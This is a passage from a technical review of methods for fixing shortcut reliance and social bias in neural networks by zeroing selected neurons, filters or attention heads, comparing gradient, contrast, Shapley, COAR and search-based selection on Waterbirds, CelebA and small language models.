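| *wd* | +4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Only *wd*, which includes the outgoing weight and keeps the sign, separates the +2.0 unit from the −0.5 unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a comparable calculation for language models. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the word scores gives the neuron's direct effect on each word's score. For a neuron in an early layer, this omits everything later layers do with its signal.

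Gradients can account for the later layers. Let *L* be the average loss over one group and *z* the weights of a filter. The gradient-size score is the length of the vector ∂*L*/∂*z*. It measures how fast the group's loss would change if the weights moved slightly in the direction that changes it fastest. Zeroing moves the weights in a different direction, from *z* to 0, and changes the loss by roughly −*z* · ∂*L*/∂*z*. Unlike the gradient's length, this estimate indicates whether zeroing harms the group (positive) or helps it (negative).

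If each toy unit reads *s* through an incoming weight of 1, the gradient of the minority loss is four times as large for the +2.0 unit as for the −0.5 unit, and opposite in sign. A score based on size preserves this ratio but not the difference in sign. The signed product is only an approximation, though, and a poor one if the loss curves sharply between *z* and 0.

### Filters with large gradients on minority images

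*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used gradient size to find the filters that mattered most to each Waterbirds group. The study trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and calculated the gradient of each group's training loss for every filter. For each group, it then zeroed the weights of the one, two or three filters with the largest gradients and measured the change in that group's training accuracy. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups.

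These figures are absolute values, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. You et al. report signed results for a closely related experiment, in which they replaced the filters' weights with small random numbers instead of zeros. When they chose filters by gradient, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 11.8 points on landbirds on water and by 3.0 to 7.0 points on waterbirds on land. Changes in majority accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +1.8 points. So the filters with the largest gradients on minority images were helping the network classify those images correctly, and a repair that zeroed them would remove the wrong units.

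You et al. conclude that the network as a whole handles the majority, while these few filters memorise minority examples. On their account, zeroing the filters removes what they memorised, which never helped the network classify new minority images. Bayat, Pezeshki et al. (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe the same general pattern, in which a network learns a simple rule that fits most of the data and memorises the examples that break it.

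The idea that a few units can store exceptions comes from Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave a tenth of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. They removed neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed. This took significantly fewer neurons for a mislabelled image than for a correctly labelled one, often only about five, and the neurons were scattered over many layers. A waterbird in a forest differs from a mislabelled image because it has a core feature that the network could have learned, so correct answers on such images need not depend on memorisation.

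The contrast between the groups is also less pronounced when counted in images. An 11.96-point change for landbirds on water is 22 of 184 training images. A 2.15-point change in the majority groups is about 23 images in the smaller group and 75 in the larger.

A difference in sensitivity would arise even without memorisation, because minority images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. Before any zeroing, the network correctly classified 47.8 per cent of the landbirds on water and 69.6 per cent of the waterbirds on land in training, compared with over 97 per cent in both majority groups. If a disturbance lowered every margin in the original toy example by 0.3, minority accuracy would fall by 9.7 points, from 30.9 to 21.2 per cent, and majority accuracy by only 0.8 points.

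Test accuracy helps to separate the two explanations. If minority images are merely fragile, zeroing filters should affect new ones about as much as those in the training set. If the filters store particular training images, zeroing them should affect new images much less. You and colleagues compared the effects on training and test images. They apparently zeroed the filters with the largest weights rather than the largest gradients, since the training figures match those they report elsewhere for the weight criterion. The table again gives the size of each change in percentage points, but not its direction.

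| Filters zeroed | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

The results for waterbirds on land fit the memorisation explanation well, but that group has only 56 training images, and the largest change in training accuracy amounts to six of them. For landbirds on water, the explanation fits when one filter is zeroed, but when two or three are zeroed, training and test accuracy change by about the same amount. The evidence therefore suggests that memorisation contributes to the effect, but doesn't show that it explains most of it. You et al. also didn't zero randomly chosen filters for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual the selected ones are.

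The CelebA results at least rule out tiny groups as the whole explanation. Zeroing one filter changed training accuracy by 10.24 points for the minority group, blond men, and by at most 4.85 points for any other group. The training set has 1,387 blond men, so a 10.24-point change is about 142 images.

Zeroing these filters would achieve very little as a repair. Test accuracy on landbirds on water was 35.7 per cent at the start, and the largest change in the table would raise it to 38.2 per cent at best. A method developed by You and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0 to 80.9 per cent, but it involves further training, so the gain is not evidence that zeroing alone would work. In each round, they make a copy of the network with the top 0.01 per cent of filters set to zero, then train the full network to produce features similar to the copy's.

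### Neurons that react to a change of religion

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) used the contrast score to choose neurons in a study of social bias in small language models, where the shortcut is a person's religion, age or race. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job, and averaged each MLP neuron's activation over each sentence. A neuron's score, which they call BiasScore, is the absolute difference between its averages for the two sentences, averaged over all pairs for that attribute. They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons.

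They measured the effect with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. An ambiguous question doesn't contain enough information to choose a person, while a disambiguated one does. The bias score is positive if a model's answers lean towards the stereotype and negative if they lean against it. The results for religion in two Llama models were as follows.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, disambiguated questions |
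|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

On disambiguated questions, zeroing 20 neurons in the larger model turned a lean towards the stereotype into a smaller lean against it. On ambiguous questions, the model still leaned towards the stereotype, but much less than before. Both changes are improvements when measured by distance from zero. But zeroing five neurons in the same model slightly increased both bias scores, and zeroing 40 in the smaller model increased both more clearly. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, but an engineer could not have predicted from the selection method which set of neurons would help.

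Martra and colleagues attribute this to BiasScore being unsigned. A neuron that strengthens the stereotype and one that weakens it can have the same score, so the selected set mixes the two, and the result depends on which kind dominates. The toy classifier behaves the same way. If an engineer zeroes the +2.0 unit and then the −0.5 unit, the weight on *s* goes from 1.5 to −0.5 and then to 0. In the other order, it rises to 2.0 before falling to 0.

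The effects on individual completions were just as unpredictable. With the same five race-related neurons set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B no longer wrote about a police officer threatening to shoot a Black man out walking, but it added racial hatred to a story about a Latino family's new neighbours. Martra and colleagues chose these examples to show the range of effects, so the examples don't indicate how often each effect occurs.

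BiasScore also doesn't measure how much a neuron affects the model's answer, because Martra and colleagues measured activations just before the neuron's outgoing weights are applied. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top neuron for religion scored 32 per cent higher than the next one, but zeroing it changed the model's overall bias scores by only 0.12 and −0.07 points. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the network compensated, but the result would be the same if the neuron encoded religion without much influence on the answers.

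The loss of general ability was small where it was measured. Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49 per cent of its performance on five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning, with individual results between 97.93 and 101.34 per cent. That average covers four sets of 5 or 20 neurons and excludes the set of 40. The larger model was not given these tests with its 20 religion neurons at zero, so the loss that accompanied the most striking result is unknown. The finding shows that zeroing a few neurons can change biased behaviour with little general damage, but the small loss is not evidence that the right neurons were zeroed.

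### What a signed score should measure

Martra and colleagues contrast their results with those of Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026). *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* reports a consistent effect from zeroing neurons in BERT, another language model. Voria and colleagues gave BERT sentences that express a stereotype with the social group left blank. They estimated how much each neuron's activation raised the probability of the stereotyped group, and selected the neurons with the largest positive effects. Zeroing these neurons lowered the model's confidence in the stereotyped answer in all nine versions of BERT they tested.

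Martra and colleagues suggest that the sign of the score explains the contrast. This is plausible, but the studies also used different models and measured different outcomes. Voria and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the expected word a lower probability. Almost any damage to a language model can raise perplexity, whereas a bias score can easily move in either direction. Perplexity also rose on control prompts about other kinds of stereotype. In one version of BERT, the average increase ratio was 2.34 on the target prompts and 2.03 on the controls, so the effect there was only slightly selective.

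A cleaner comparison comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, who tried two signed scores on the same models. Their own score concerns the gap between two groups, such as women and men. Let *g*(*x*) be the absolute difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the two groups when a neuron's activation is *x*, and let *a* be its normal activation. The score is

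*a* × ∫₀¹ *g*′(*ta*) d*t* = *g*(*a*) − *g*(0).

The left side adds up gradients as the activation rises from zero to its normal value, which Liu and colleagues approximate in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals the right side, which is the amount by which zeroing this one neuron would narrow the gap on that input. The absolute value applies to the gap between the groups, not to the neuron's effect, so a neuron that keeps the gap small has a negative score.

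Their alternative used ordinary integrated gradients, which apply the same procedure to the probability of a single answer. They scored neurons separately for each group and zeroed the combined set. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful sentence as more likely than an unrelated one.

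| Neurons zeroed in RoBERTa | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.46 | 91.70 |
| Those that widen the gap | 57.43 | 91.39 |
| Those that support either group | 53.82 | 30.61 |

Zeroing the neurons that support either group brought the stereotype score closest to 50, but it severely damaged the model. Liu and colleagues explain that this set includes neurons that store other useful knowledge about the groups. A neuron that raises the probability of both "female" and "male" may simply help the model recognise that the sentence needs a word for gender. The combined set is probably also larger, which may explain some of the damage. In a separate test of a related model, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons barely changed the gap, so the neurons that widen it do have a specific effect.

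Voria and colleagues' score is also based on a single answer, which may be why performance on their control prompts got worse. For Waterbirds, a score based only on the probability of "waterbird" would have the same weakness, because it would be high both for units that respond to webbed feet and for units that respond to water. The Waterbirds counterpart of Liu and colleagues' gap is the difference in margin between birds of the same type on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

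## Choosing units by the measured effect of removing them

The most direct way to find out what a unit does is to remove it and measure the change. The measurement shows whether removal helps or hurts, includes how later layers respond, and uses the same operation as the repair. This approach has produced the strongest evidence so far that zeroing alone can raise worst-group accuracy. The main difficulty is that a repair usually removes many units, and their joint effect is rarely the sum of their separate effects.

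*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) selected three attention heads in a chest X-ray classifier because their attention was concentrated on annotations in the image. Zeroing all three changed the prediction for 9.8 per cent of the images with the spurious signal and 11.7 per cent of the normal images. Although the heads attended to the annotations, removing the heads had no specific effect on the images that contained them, which is why the effect of removal needs to be measured.

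### Removing one unit at a time

*Leave-one-out* removes each unit in turn and keeps all the others. Let *V* be any measure of performance, such as accuracy or the average margin, and let *N* be the full set of units. The score of unit *i* is

*V*(*N*) − *V*(*N* without *i*).

A negative score means that the network does better without the unit.

Leave-one-out misses that a unit's effect can depend on which other units are still active, as the toy classifier with two shortcut units shows. With worst-group accuracy as *V*, leave-one-out correctly marks the +2.0 unit for removal. It marks the −0.5 unit as useful, because zeroing that unit alone lowers accuracy from 30.9 to 15.9 per cent. But once the +2.0 unit is gone, zeroing the −0.5 unit raises accuracy from 69.1 to 84.1 per cent.

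In this example, the units interact only because the effect is measured by accuracy, which depends on how many margins cross zero. In earlier layers, even the margin changes from removing units one at a time don't sum to the change from removing them together.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an extreme case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three heads that normally copy the right name into the answer changes that name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those three together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven individual effects. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless unit in any unit-by-unit measurement of the intact network.

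To address this, the study measures each head's effect twice, before and after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. This method places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for leave-one-out. An engineer could look for hidden copies of a shortcut the same way, by zeroing the most obvious units and then scoring the rest again. However, the method needs a first set of units to start from, and the study tested it on abilities of language models, not on shortcuts.

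### Averaging over many incomplete networks

Ghorbani and Zou deal with interactions by measuring each unit's effect in many incomplete versions of the network. Their method, Neuron Shapley, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a reward among players who cooperate. With *n* units, the value of unit *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

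where the sum runs over every set *S* of units that excludes *i*, *V*(*S*) is the performance with only those units active, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets of the same size. An equivalent procedure is to switch the units on one at a time in a random order, note how much performance changes when unit *i* joins, and average this over all orders.

The formula is the only one with all three of these properties. A unit that never affects performance gets a value of zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each unit's value is the sum of its values under those two measures.

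The toy's two units can join in only two orders. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, as each unit joins.

| Order of joining | Change from the +2.0 unit | Change from the −0.5 unit |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 unit first | −68.2 | +15.0 |
| −0.5 unit first | −38.2 | −15.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −53.2 | 0 |

The Shapley value is more informative than leave-one-out here, since the −0.5 unit no longer appears useful. But the unit's value is zero, which gives the engineer no reason to remove it, even though the best repair does remove it. This happens because a Shapley value averages a unit's effect over many possible networks, while the engineer cares about the one that remains after the repair.

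An exact calculation would need an evaluation for every possible set of units, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. They remove filters one at a time in a random order and record each change in performance. Two shortcuts in the calculation save time:

- They stop a sequence once performance falls below a threshold, and count the effect of all remaining filters as zero. In Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters, removing about 10 per cent at random is enough to destroy performance, so most of each sequence needs no evaluation.
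- They keep a confidence interval for each filter's value, and continue sampling only the filters whose interval still includes the value of the hundredth-ranked filter. This cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11 in their test.

Stopping early also makes the values more relevant to a repair, because only fairly complete networks then contribute to them.

Ghorbani and Zou fix each removed filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images, so their results are evidence for mean ablation rather than zeroing.

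They first used the values to find filters that matter for ordinary accuracy. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing twenty cut it to 8 per cent. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Removing a few units can therefore leave accuracy unchanged or eliminate most of it, depending on which units are removed.

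### The face experiment

For their test of biased predictions, Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a small image network with 2,976 filters, to classify the faces in CelebA as male or female. It classified 98.0 per cent of the CelebA test images correctly. On PPB, a set of faces that represents Black women, white women, Black men and white men equally, its accuracy was 84.9 per cent overall and 54.7 per cent for Black women.

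They took accuracy on PPB as *V* and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9 per cent and overall accuracy on PPB to 91.7 per cent, while accuracy on CelebA fell slightly. They chose the filters using half of the PPB images and measured the result on the other half, so the gain doesn't come from testing on the images used for selection. Both halves come from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would work on other photographs of Black women.

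For comparison, they also chose filters by *conductance*, a score based on integrated gradients. Removing 105 filters chosen this way raised accuracy on PPB to 88.7 per cent, a smaller gain than Neuron Shapley achieved by removing far fewer filters.

The reported averages suggest that accuracy on men fell. If the four groups count equally, a rise of 6.8 points in overall accuracy means a total gain of 27.2 points across the groups, which is what Black women alone gained. Ghorbani and Zou report that accuracy on white women also rose substantially, so accuracy on men must have fallen by about as much in total. Part of the repair may therefore be a general tilt towards "female", like the tilt that zeroing the 0/2 unit causes in the toy classifier. It is also unclear whether the original errors came from a shortcut, since a network can fail on Black women because it has seen few of them, without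 relying on any particular cue.

Ghorbani and Zou also trained a version of SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters, which made the network rely on them more evenly. The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing almost half of the filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, did little harm. Removing the thirty most valuable filters still destroyed the network's performance.

### Predicting the effect of removing a set

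COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, fits a simple model that predicts what will happen to the margin when an engineer removes any given set of units. The name stands for "component attribution via regression". For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it works as follows for each image:

1. Choose 5 per cent of the 22,720 filters at random and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the image through the damaged network and record the margin.
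3. Restore the filters and repeat with new random sets, 100,000 times in all.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which filters were active:

margin ≈ *b* + the sum of *wᵢ* over the active filters.

The coefficient *wᵢ* estimates how much filter *i* adds to the margin on that image when about 5 per cent of the other filters are missing. A negative coefficient means the filter pushes the network towards a wrong answer. To predict the effect of zeroing a set of filters, the engineer adds their coefficients and reverses the sign.

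Like a Shapley value, the coefficient reflects a unit's average effect across many incomplete networks, but here every network is missing the same number of units. The regression cannot represent specific interactions, such as a filter that matters only when another one is absent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is wrong for a deep network but test how well it predicts anyway.

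For each test image, Shah and colleagues zeroed new random sets of filters and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. On the ImageNet network, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the four alternatives they tried. Squaring these correlations suggests that COAR's predictions accounted for roughly 42 per cent of the variation in the margin, and those of leave-one-out for roughly 12 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and 10 per cent of the filters removed, COAR reached 0.74. Its correlation fell to 0.68 when they removed 15 per cent of the filters but kept the coefficients they had fitted at 10 per cent.

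These tests used large random sets of units, whereas the repairs below remove about 1 per cent of the units or fewer, chosen deliberately. Leave-one-out might score higher than 0.34 in such nearly intact networks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that COAR predicts better than leave-one-out, but not that a repair based on leave-one-out would fail.

### From predictions to a repair

To choose units for zeroing, Shah and colleagues compare *target* examples, on which they want the network to improve, with *reference* examples, on which it should stay the same. They call this procedure COAR-Edit. For each filter, they calculate

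*t* = (*m*_T − *m*_R) / √(*v*_T/*n*_T + *v*_R/*n*_R),

where *m* is the filter's average coefficient over the target (T) or reference (R) examples, *v* is the variance of the coefficients and *n* is the number of examples. Then they zero the *k* filters with the most negative values of *t*.

Suppose a filter lowers the margin by 0.20 on average over ten target images and raises it by 0.05 over ten reference images, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both sets. Then *t* = −0.25 / 0.089 = −2.8. A filter that responds to the background should show this pattern if the targets are waterbirds on land and most references are birds on matching backgrounds.

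The *t* value only ranks the filters. Even if no filter really differed between the two sets, about 227 of the 22,720 would pass a one-sided test at the 1 per cent level by chance. Shah and colleagues zeroed roughly that many for Waterbirds, so the evidence that they chose well has to come from the accuracy of the repaired network. A very negative *t* also does not guarantee that a filter harms the target images. A filter that helps the targets slightly and the references much more has a negative *t* too, and zeroing it would narrow the gap by making the network worse on both sets.

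Shah and colleagues chose *k* by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They applied the procedure to two ResNet-50 networks trained with standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA, and to two other classifiers in which the misleading cue was artificial or easy to add.

| Classifier | Units zeroed | Accuracy where the cue misleads | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 filters | Worst group: 64% to 83% | No fall in average or group-balanced accuracy |
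| ResNet-50, CelebA | 26 of 22,720 filters | Worst group: 47% to 85% | Group-balanced accuracy up from 84% to 90%, average accuracy down 5 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 with a planted blue square | 25 filters (about 1%) | Images with the square: 37% to 84% | Change of at most 1 point on images without it |
| CLIP, images with misleading words | 300 of 82,944 weight rows | Added words: 51% to 89%; real words: 54% to 86% | No loss on images without the words |

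The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are far too large to be sampling noise, even with only 180 blond men in the CelebA test set. Shah and colleagues describe them as comparable to those of specialised training methods, including the one that Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds. No weights changed except those set to zero. These two results are the best available evidence that zeroing by itself can make a biased classifier much more reliable on its worst group.

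It is less clear how the repair works. On Waterbirds, the targets were waterbirds on land, and the references came from all the other groups, including landbirds. A filter that favours "landbird" whatever the background lowers the margin on waterbirds and raises it on landbirds, so it would get a very negative *t*. Zeroing it would make the network more likely to answer "waterbird" without affecting the shortcut. Since most training images show landbirds, this change could by itself help the worst group. On CelebA, a filter that favours "non-blond" for everyone would likewise be picked for removal, because the targets are blond men and the references mostly have other hair colours. Leaving all filters active and adjusting only the offset between the two classes on the same examples could show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

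On CelebA, the gain for blond men came with losses in other groups. Blond men gained at least 38 points, which alone would raise the mean over the four groups by 9.5 points, but group-balanced accuracy rose by only 6. The other three groups must therefore have lost about 14 points in total. Average accuracy also fell because those groups make up 99 per cent of the test set.

The experiment with the blue square avoids the problem. Shah and colleagues added the square to half of the training images of aeroplanes, so the network learned to answer "aeroplane" when it saw the square. As targets and references they used the same ten images with and without the square, so the classes were the same in both sets and only the square differed. After the repair, the correlation between the network's outputs on the same image with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92, which shows that the network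 had come to depend less on the square. But a small square that always looks the same is probably much easier to isolate than a forest or a lake.

CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, can mistake a household object for a taxi if the word "taxi" appears in the picture. Shah and colleagues again used pairs of images, adding the words themselves, and the repair also worked on photographs with real written labels. This is evidence that a repair can carry over from an artificial version of a cue to a natural one. The same approach would be possible for Waterbirds, whose images are composites.

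Shah and colleagues report a single result for each data set, without a range across training runs or choices of examples. A range would be useful because the selection data contain so few examples.

### Searching for a set of neurons

An engineer can also test removing whole sets of units and choose the one that works best to remove, instead of scoring each unit separately. Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this in *NeuFair* for small networks that make predictions about people from tables of data, such as whether someone has a high income or will default on a loan. They measured bias as the largest gap in accuracy between two groups within the same class, such as men and women who have a high income.

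Their main search method is *simulated annealing*. It starts from a random set of neurons and repeatedly adds or removes one. A change that lowers the cost always stands. A change that raises the cost sometimes stands too, with a probability that falls during the search, so that the search does not get stuck at the first fairly good set. The cost is the bias on a validation set, plus a large penalty if the F1 score drops below 98 per cent of its original value. (F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives that the network finds.)

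The table shows the bias, in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs. MEPS16 is a survey of medical spending, and COMPAS is a set of criminal records.

| Data set and attribute | Original, test | Best single neuron removed, test | Searched set removed, validation | Searched set removed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS16, race | 20.6 | 19.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Bank marketing, age | 14.7 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
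| Adult income, sex | 11.6 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Credit default, sex | 9.0 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

On every data set except COMPAS, which had little bias to begin with, removing the set of neurons found by the search reduced bias much more than removing the best single neuron. This is strong evidence that a repair often requires removing several neurons. But bias was consistently higher on the test data than on the validation data used to guide the search. A search through millions of sets will find some that work well on the validation examples by chance, so an engineer has to measure the result on separate data.

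The F1 score fell on all the test sets, for example from 0.533 to 0.507 on MEPS16, but accuracy on MEPS16 rose from 78.8 to 85.3 per cent. The repaired network predicted "no" more often, and 83 per cent of the people in that data set are in the "no" class. A network that always predicted "no" would have no bias by this measure, so the search needs the penalty on F1.

Dasu and colleagues also measured the best that zeroing can do in networks with only 32 hidden neurons. They trained the networks on the income data and tried all 43,076,484 ways of removing between four and nine of the neurons, which took 60 hours. More than 92 per cent of the sets pushed F1 below the limit. In five training runs, the best sets cut the bias from 14.1 to 6.4 points, 8.9 to 5.3, 8.4 to 5.8, 17.9 to 13.7 and 8.1 to 5.3. Simulated annealing came within 0.1 points of each optimum in an hour, so a better search would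 have gained almost nothing. Even the best sets left between 46 and 77 per cent of the bias in place, at least in these very small networks, where each neuron probably serves several functions.

For large models, testing each set directly takes too long. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) needed about 13 minutes to measure the effect of removing one set of attention heads from Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. So they measured the effects of removing tens of thousands of random sets, using small samples of prompts, and trained a small neural network to predict the results. COAR uses the same idea, but with a regression instead of a nonlinear model. The small network predicts the effect of removing a set in about a third of a millisecond, which makes simulated annealing practical.

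Dasu and colleagues compared their search with an earlier method that scores each head by the effect of removing it alone, protects the heads most important for language, and removes the most biased of the rest. In four of six language models, the search found a set with both lower gender bias and better language performance. In the other two, it did better on one measure and worse on the other. The bias measure compares how toxic a model's text is when it writes about different groups, so, as Dasu and colleagues point out, a model that produces meaningless text scores as unbiased. The comparison still supports the view that the effects of removing units one at a time are a poor guide to the effect of removing several together.

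### Labels, computing time and alternatives to zeroing

These methods need little data to score the units but more to decide how many to remove. Shah and colleagues report using 20 random training examples from each group in their main text, but their appendix lists ten target and ten reference images for Waterbirds, and twenty of each for CelebA. Either number is small, and the rest of the training set needs no group labels. But tracking worst-group accuracy to set *k* requires group labels for the validation set too, so the method needs more labels than those numbers suggest. The Waterbirds validation set is also free of the shortcut. Ghorbani and Zou needed a set of faces with equal numbers from each group, which may be harder to obtain than a few dozen labelled examples.

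Computing time is a bigger obstacle for Neuron Shapley than for COAR. Scoring the filters of Inception-v3 with Neuron Shapley took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. COAR needs 100,000 runs per image for a ResNet-50, but a modern graphics processor can run many images at once. Shah and colleagues found that COAR still predicted better than leave-one-out on ImageNet with 20,000 runs per image, slightly fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out needs.

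No independent group appears to have published a replication of the face experiment or of the Waterbirds and CelebA repairs. Later work has mostly used the scores for other purposes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses Shapley values to study what units contribute, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses them to decide which neurons matter when a network learns one task after another.

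Researchers who want to repair networks have moved towards changing weights instead of zeroing them. Shah and colleagues had already written that ablation is "likely not the most effective way of editing a model". They used ablation to test whether COAR had found the right components, and suggested combining COAR with finer, gradient-based adjustments. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) takes a similar approach on Waterbirds, editing a ResNet-34 using ten images with the misleading cue removed, and reports a significant improvement.

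In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate suspicious neurons with a fast approximation of Shapley values, then search for better weights for them. Their score is unsigned, like BiasScore, but this matters less than it would for zeroing because the search can strengthen a neuron as well as weaken it. On a combined measure of fairness and accuracy, their method did up to 11.82 per cent better than one that freezes the outputs of faulty neurons. The two methods also choose their neurons differently, so adjusting the weights may account for only part of that lead.

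## Whether a shortcut sits in separate neurons

Some neurons carry core features as well as the shortcut, and zeroing them removes both. This entanglement undermines the argument for zeroing. Redundancy weakens it too, because when many neurons carry the same shortcut, zeroing a few leaves the rest in place. Trained networks show both entanglement and redundancy, to degrees that vary with the architecture and the training.

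### Entanglement and redundancy in the toy classifier

In the toy classifier, one unit outputs the core signal *c* and another outputs the shortcut *s*. Suppose two mixed units replace them:

*u*₁ = (*c* + *s*)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*c* − *s*)/√2.

This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees and loses no information, because adding the units recovers *c* and subtracting them recovers *s*. The score *c* + 1.5*s* becomes 1.77*u*₁ − 0.35*u*₂, which gives the same decisions, but zeroing now works much less well.

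| Units zeroed | Remaining score is proportional to | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | *c* + 1.5*s* | 99.4% | 30.9% |
| *u*₁ | *s* − *c* | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| *u*₂ | *c* + *s* | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Zeroing *u*₂ helps the minority groups somewhat, but zeroing *u*₁ is worse than doing nothing because the core signal then pushes the classifier toward the wrong class. Zeroing both leaves no signal. No choice of units reaches the 84.1 per cent that zeroing *s* achieved.

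Milder mixing does less harm. If the rotation angle is *θ*, zeroing the unit that mostly carries the shortcut leaves a score proportional to *c* + *s* tan *θ*. Minority accuracy is 79.5 per cent at 10 degrees, 73.8 per cent at 20 degrees and 66.4 per cent at 30 degrees. Zeroing can therefore be useful even if premise 2 holds only approximately.

The mixing may also be confined to one layer. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ receive *c* and *s* from separate units in an earlier layer, zeroing the earlier *s* unit turns both into *c*/√2. The score becomes *c*, and accuracy is 84.1 per cent in every group. Zeroing only the two connections from the *s* unit has the same effect. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, favour zeroing single weights for a related reason. They think masking whole units in the last hidden layer is unlikely to work unless training has forced the two signals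 apart, because the shortcut may be spread across many units there.

To isolate redundancy, suppose ten units each output *s* with a weight of 0.15, instead of one unit with a weight of 1.5.

| Shortcut units zeroed | Weight left on *s* | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 99.4% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 99.1% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 96.0% | 59.9% |
| 9 | 0.15 | 87.5% | 80.2% |
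| 10 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Redundancy is a less serious problem than entanglement here, since zeroing all ten units still removes the shortcut. But each unit has only a small effect when zeroed alone, so an engineer could easily miss some of them.

A repair is easier when more than one unit carries the core signal. If a third unit in the rotated toy example also outputs *c*, with a positive weight, the engineer can zero both mixed units and the classifier will still decide on *c* alone. Premise 2 is therefore stricter than necessary, because the zeroed units may carry core features as long as the remaining units carry them too.

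Image networks have a lot of redundancy in their last hidden layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and picked 20 per cent of its last 2,048 units at random. On CIFAR-10, a new linear classifier that used only those units came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of a classifier that used all 2,048. How many units a classifier can do without depends on the task. To keep 90 per cent of the full accuracy, they could discard 90 per cent of the units for CIFAR-10 but only 20 per cent for telling 102 kinds of flower apart.

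They did not study shortcuts, but the difference between water and forest is about as coarse as the differences between CIFAR-10 classes, so a background cue is probably highly redundant too. The shape of a bird may be less redundant, like the features that distinguish flowers. The network would then hold many copies of the shortcut and fewer of the core feature, which is the less favourable combination for a repair.

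### Sorting neurons by where they look

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used Waterbirds to test whether separate neurons respond to the bird and the background. They used three networks trained on other images: a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. They kept each network's weights fixed and worked with the neurons in its last hidden layer.

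1. An automatic segmentation program marked which pixels of each training image belonged to the bird.
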